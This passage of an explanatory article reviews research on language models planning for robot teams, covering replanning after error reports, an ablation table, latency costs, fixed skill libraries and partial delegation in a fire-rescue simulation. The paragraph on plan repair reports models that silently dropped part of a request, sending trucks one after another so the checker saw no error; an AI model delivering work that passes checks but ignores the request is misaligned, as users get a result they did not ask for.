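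In the truck example, the routes cross, so trucks that set off together collide in the middle. After a report that the trucks had broken the safety distance, the model sent one truck on a 37-metre detour, which was too long to finish within its 20-second deadline at 1 metre per second. After a second report, the model planned two routes of exactly 20 metres that kept the trucks about 7 metres apart. The table gives the percentage of runs that carried out the original request.

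| Version of the system | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 87.9 | 76.4 | 81.4 |
| No early check for contradictions | 73.6 | 73.6 | 78.6 |
| Replanning after a bare error message | 63.6 | 65.0 | 58.6 |
| No replanning | 54.3 | 42.1 | 50.0 |

Replanning helped all three models, and detailed error reports helped them further. In the truck scene, Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded in 95% of runs with the full system and in none when it was told only that an error had occurred. The early check clearly helped GPT-5, but the difference for each of the other two models was only four runs out of 140 and could be due to chance.

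When a model repairs a plan, it can introduce a new failure by dropping part of the request. After a collision report, some models sent the trucks one after the other, which was safe but ignored the request to drive at the same time. The control software detected no error in the new plan, so it sent no further feedback. Overall, GPT-5's system found workable movements in 128 runs, but in five of them the result didn't match the request.

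Replanning also makes runs longer. Successful GPT-5 runs took an average of 314 seconds with the full system and 184 seconds without replanning. Five minutes may be acceptable before a rescue mission, but not while someone is moving the cup that a robot is about to grasp. Li and colleagues observe that feedback tends to replace one bottleneck with another, because it adds waiting time, calls to the model or longer discussions between robots.

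### The cost in flexibility

All this added structure could stop a language model from handling requests nobody planned for, which is the main reason to use one. Li and colleagues point out that a fixed library of skills prevents the model from inventing actions but also limits the robots to tasks the library covers. For example, if no skill involves wiping, the robot can't clean up spilled milk, however good its planner is.

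Forcing a model's answer into a required format can make its plans worse. Tuzov and colleagues asked models to write typed plans for 44 commands, with and without software that enforced the format. Qwen3.5-9B, run locally, passed 87.3% of the checks without enforcement and 19.1% with it. A much larger Qwen model did about equally well both ways (93.2% without and 95.0% with).

But letting a model write its own high-level actions can also hurt performance, at least for small models. Mao and Perrault trained a version of Qwen3-4B to do this instead of picking actions from a menu. It collected 59.7 apples in Cleanup, compared with 93.25 with the menu, and never delivered a soup in Overcooked. It often wrote actions that were impossible or did nothing. Stronger models might use this freedom better, but the experiment didn't include any.

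A system can also impose structure only on the parts of a job that ordinary software does well. In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues, 2026), a language model directs drones and ground robots in a simulated city where a fire is spreading and people keep moving. The model hands some drones to a search program that keeps them flying over the city without further instructions. For the other robots, it writes tasks such as inspecting a street. Software checks that each task uses a real skill and a real place, and an optimiser gives each task to a robot that can reach it quickly. The model can revise the tasks whenever one fails or new people appear.

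The system rescued 98% of civilians, compared with 89% for the best alternative, and used a sixth as much text. The model could therefore respond to a changing emergency even though software made many of the decisions. It still chose from a fixed list of skills, so it could adapt to new situations but not take new kinds of action.

The planner needs a way to decline requests outside the list. The typed plans of Tuzov and colleagues allow this with a "do nothing" step, which can include a reason that a person can read. This step helps only if the planner detects that it can't do the task, which GPT-4o and other older models rarely did when given unsolvable tasks.
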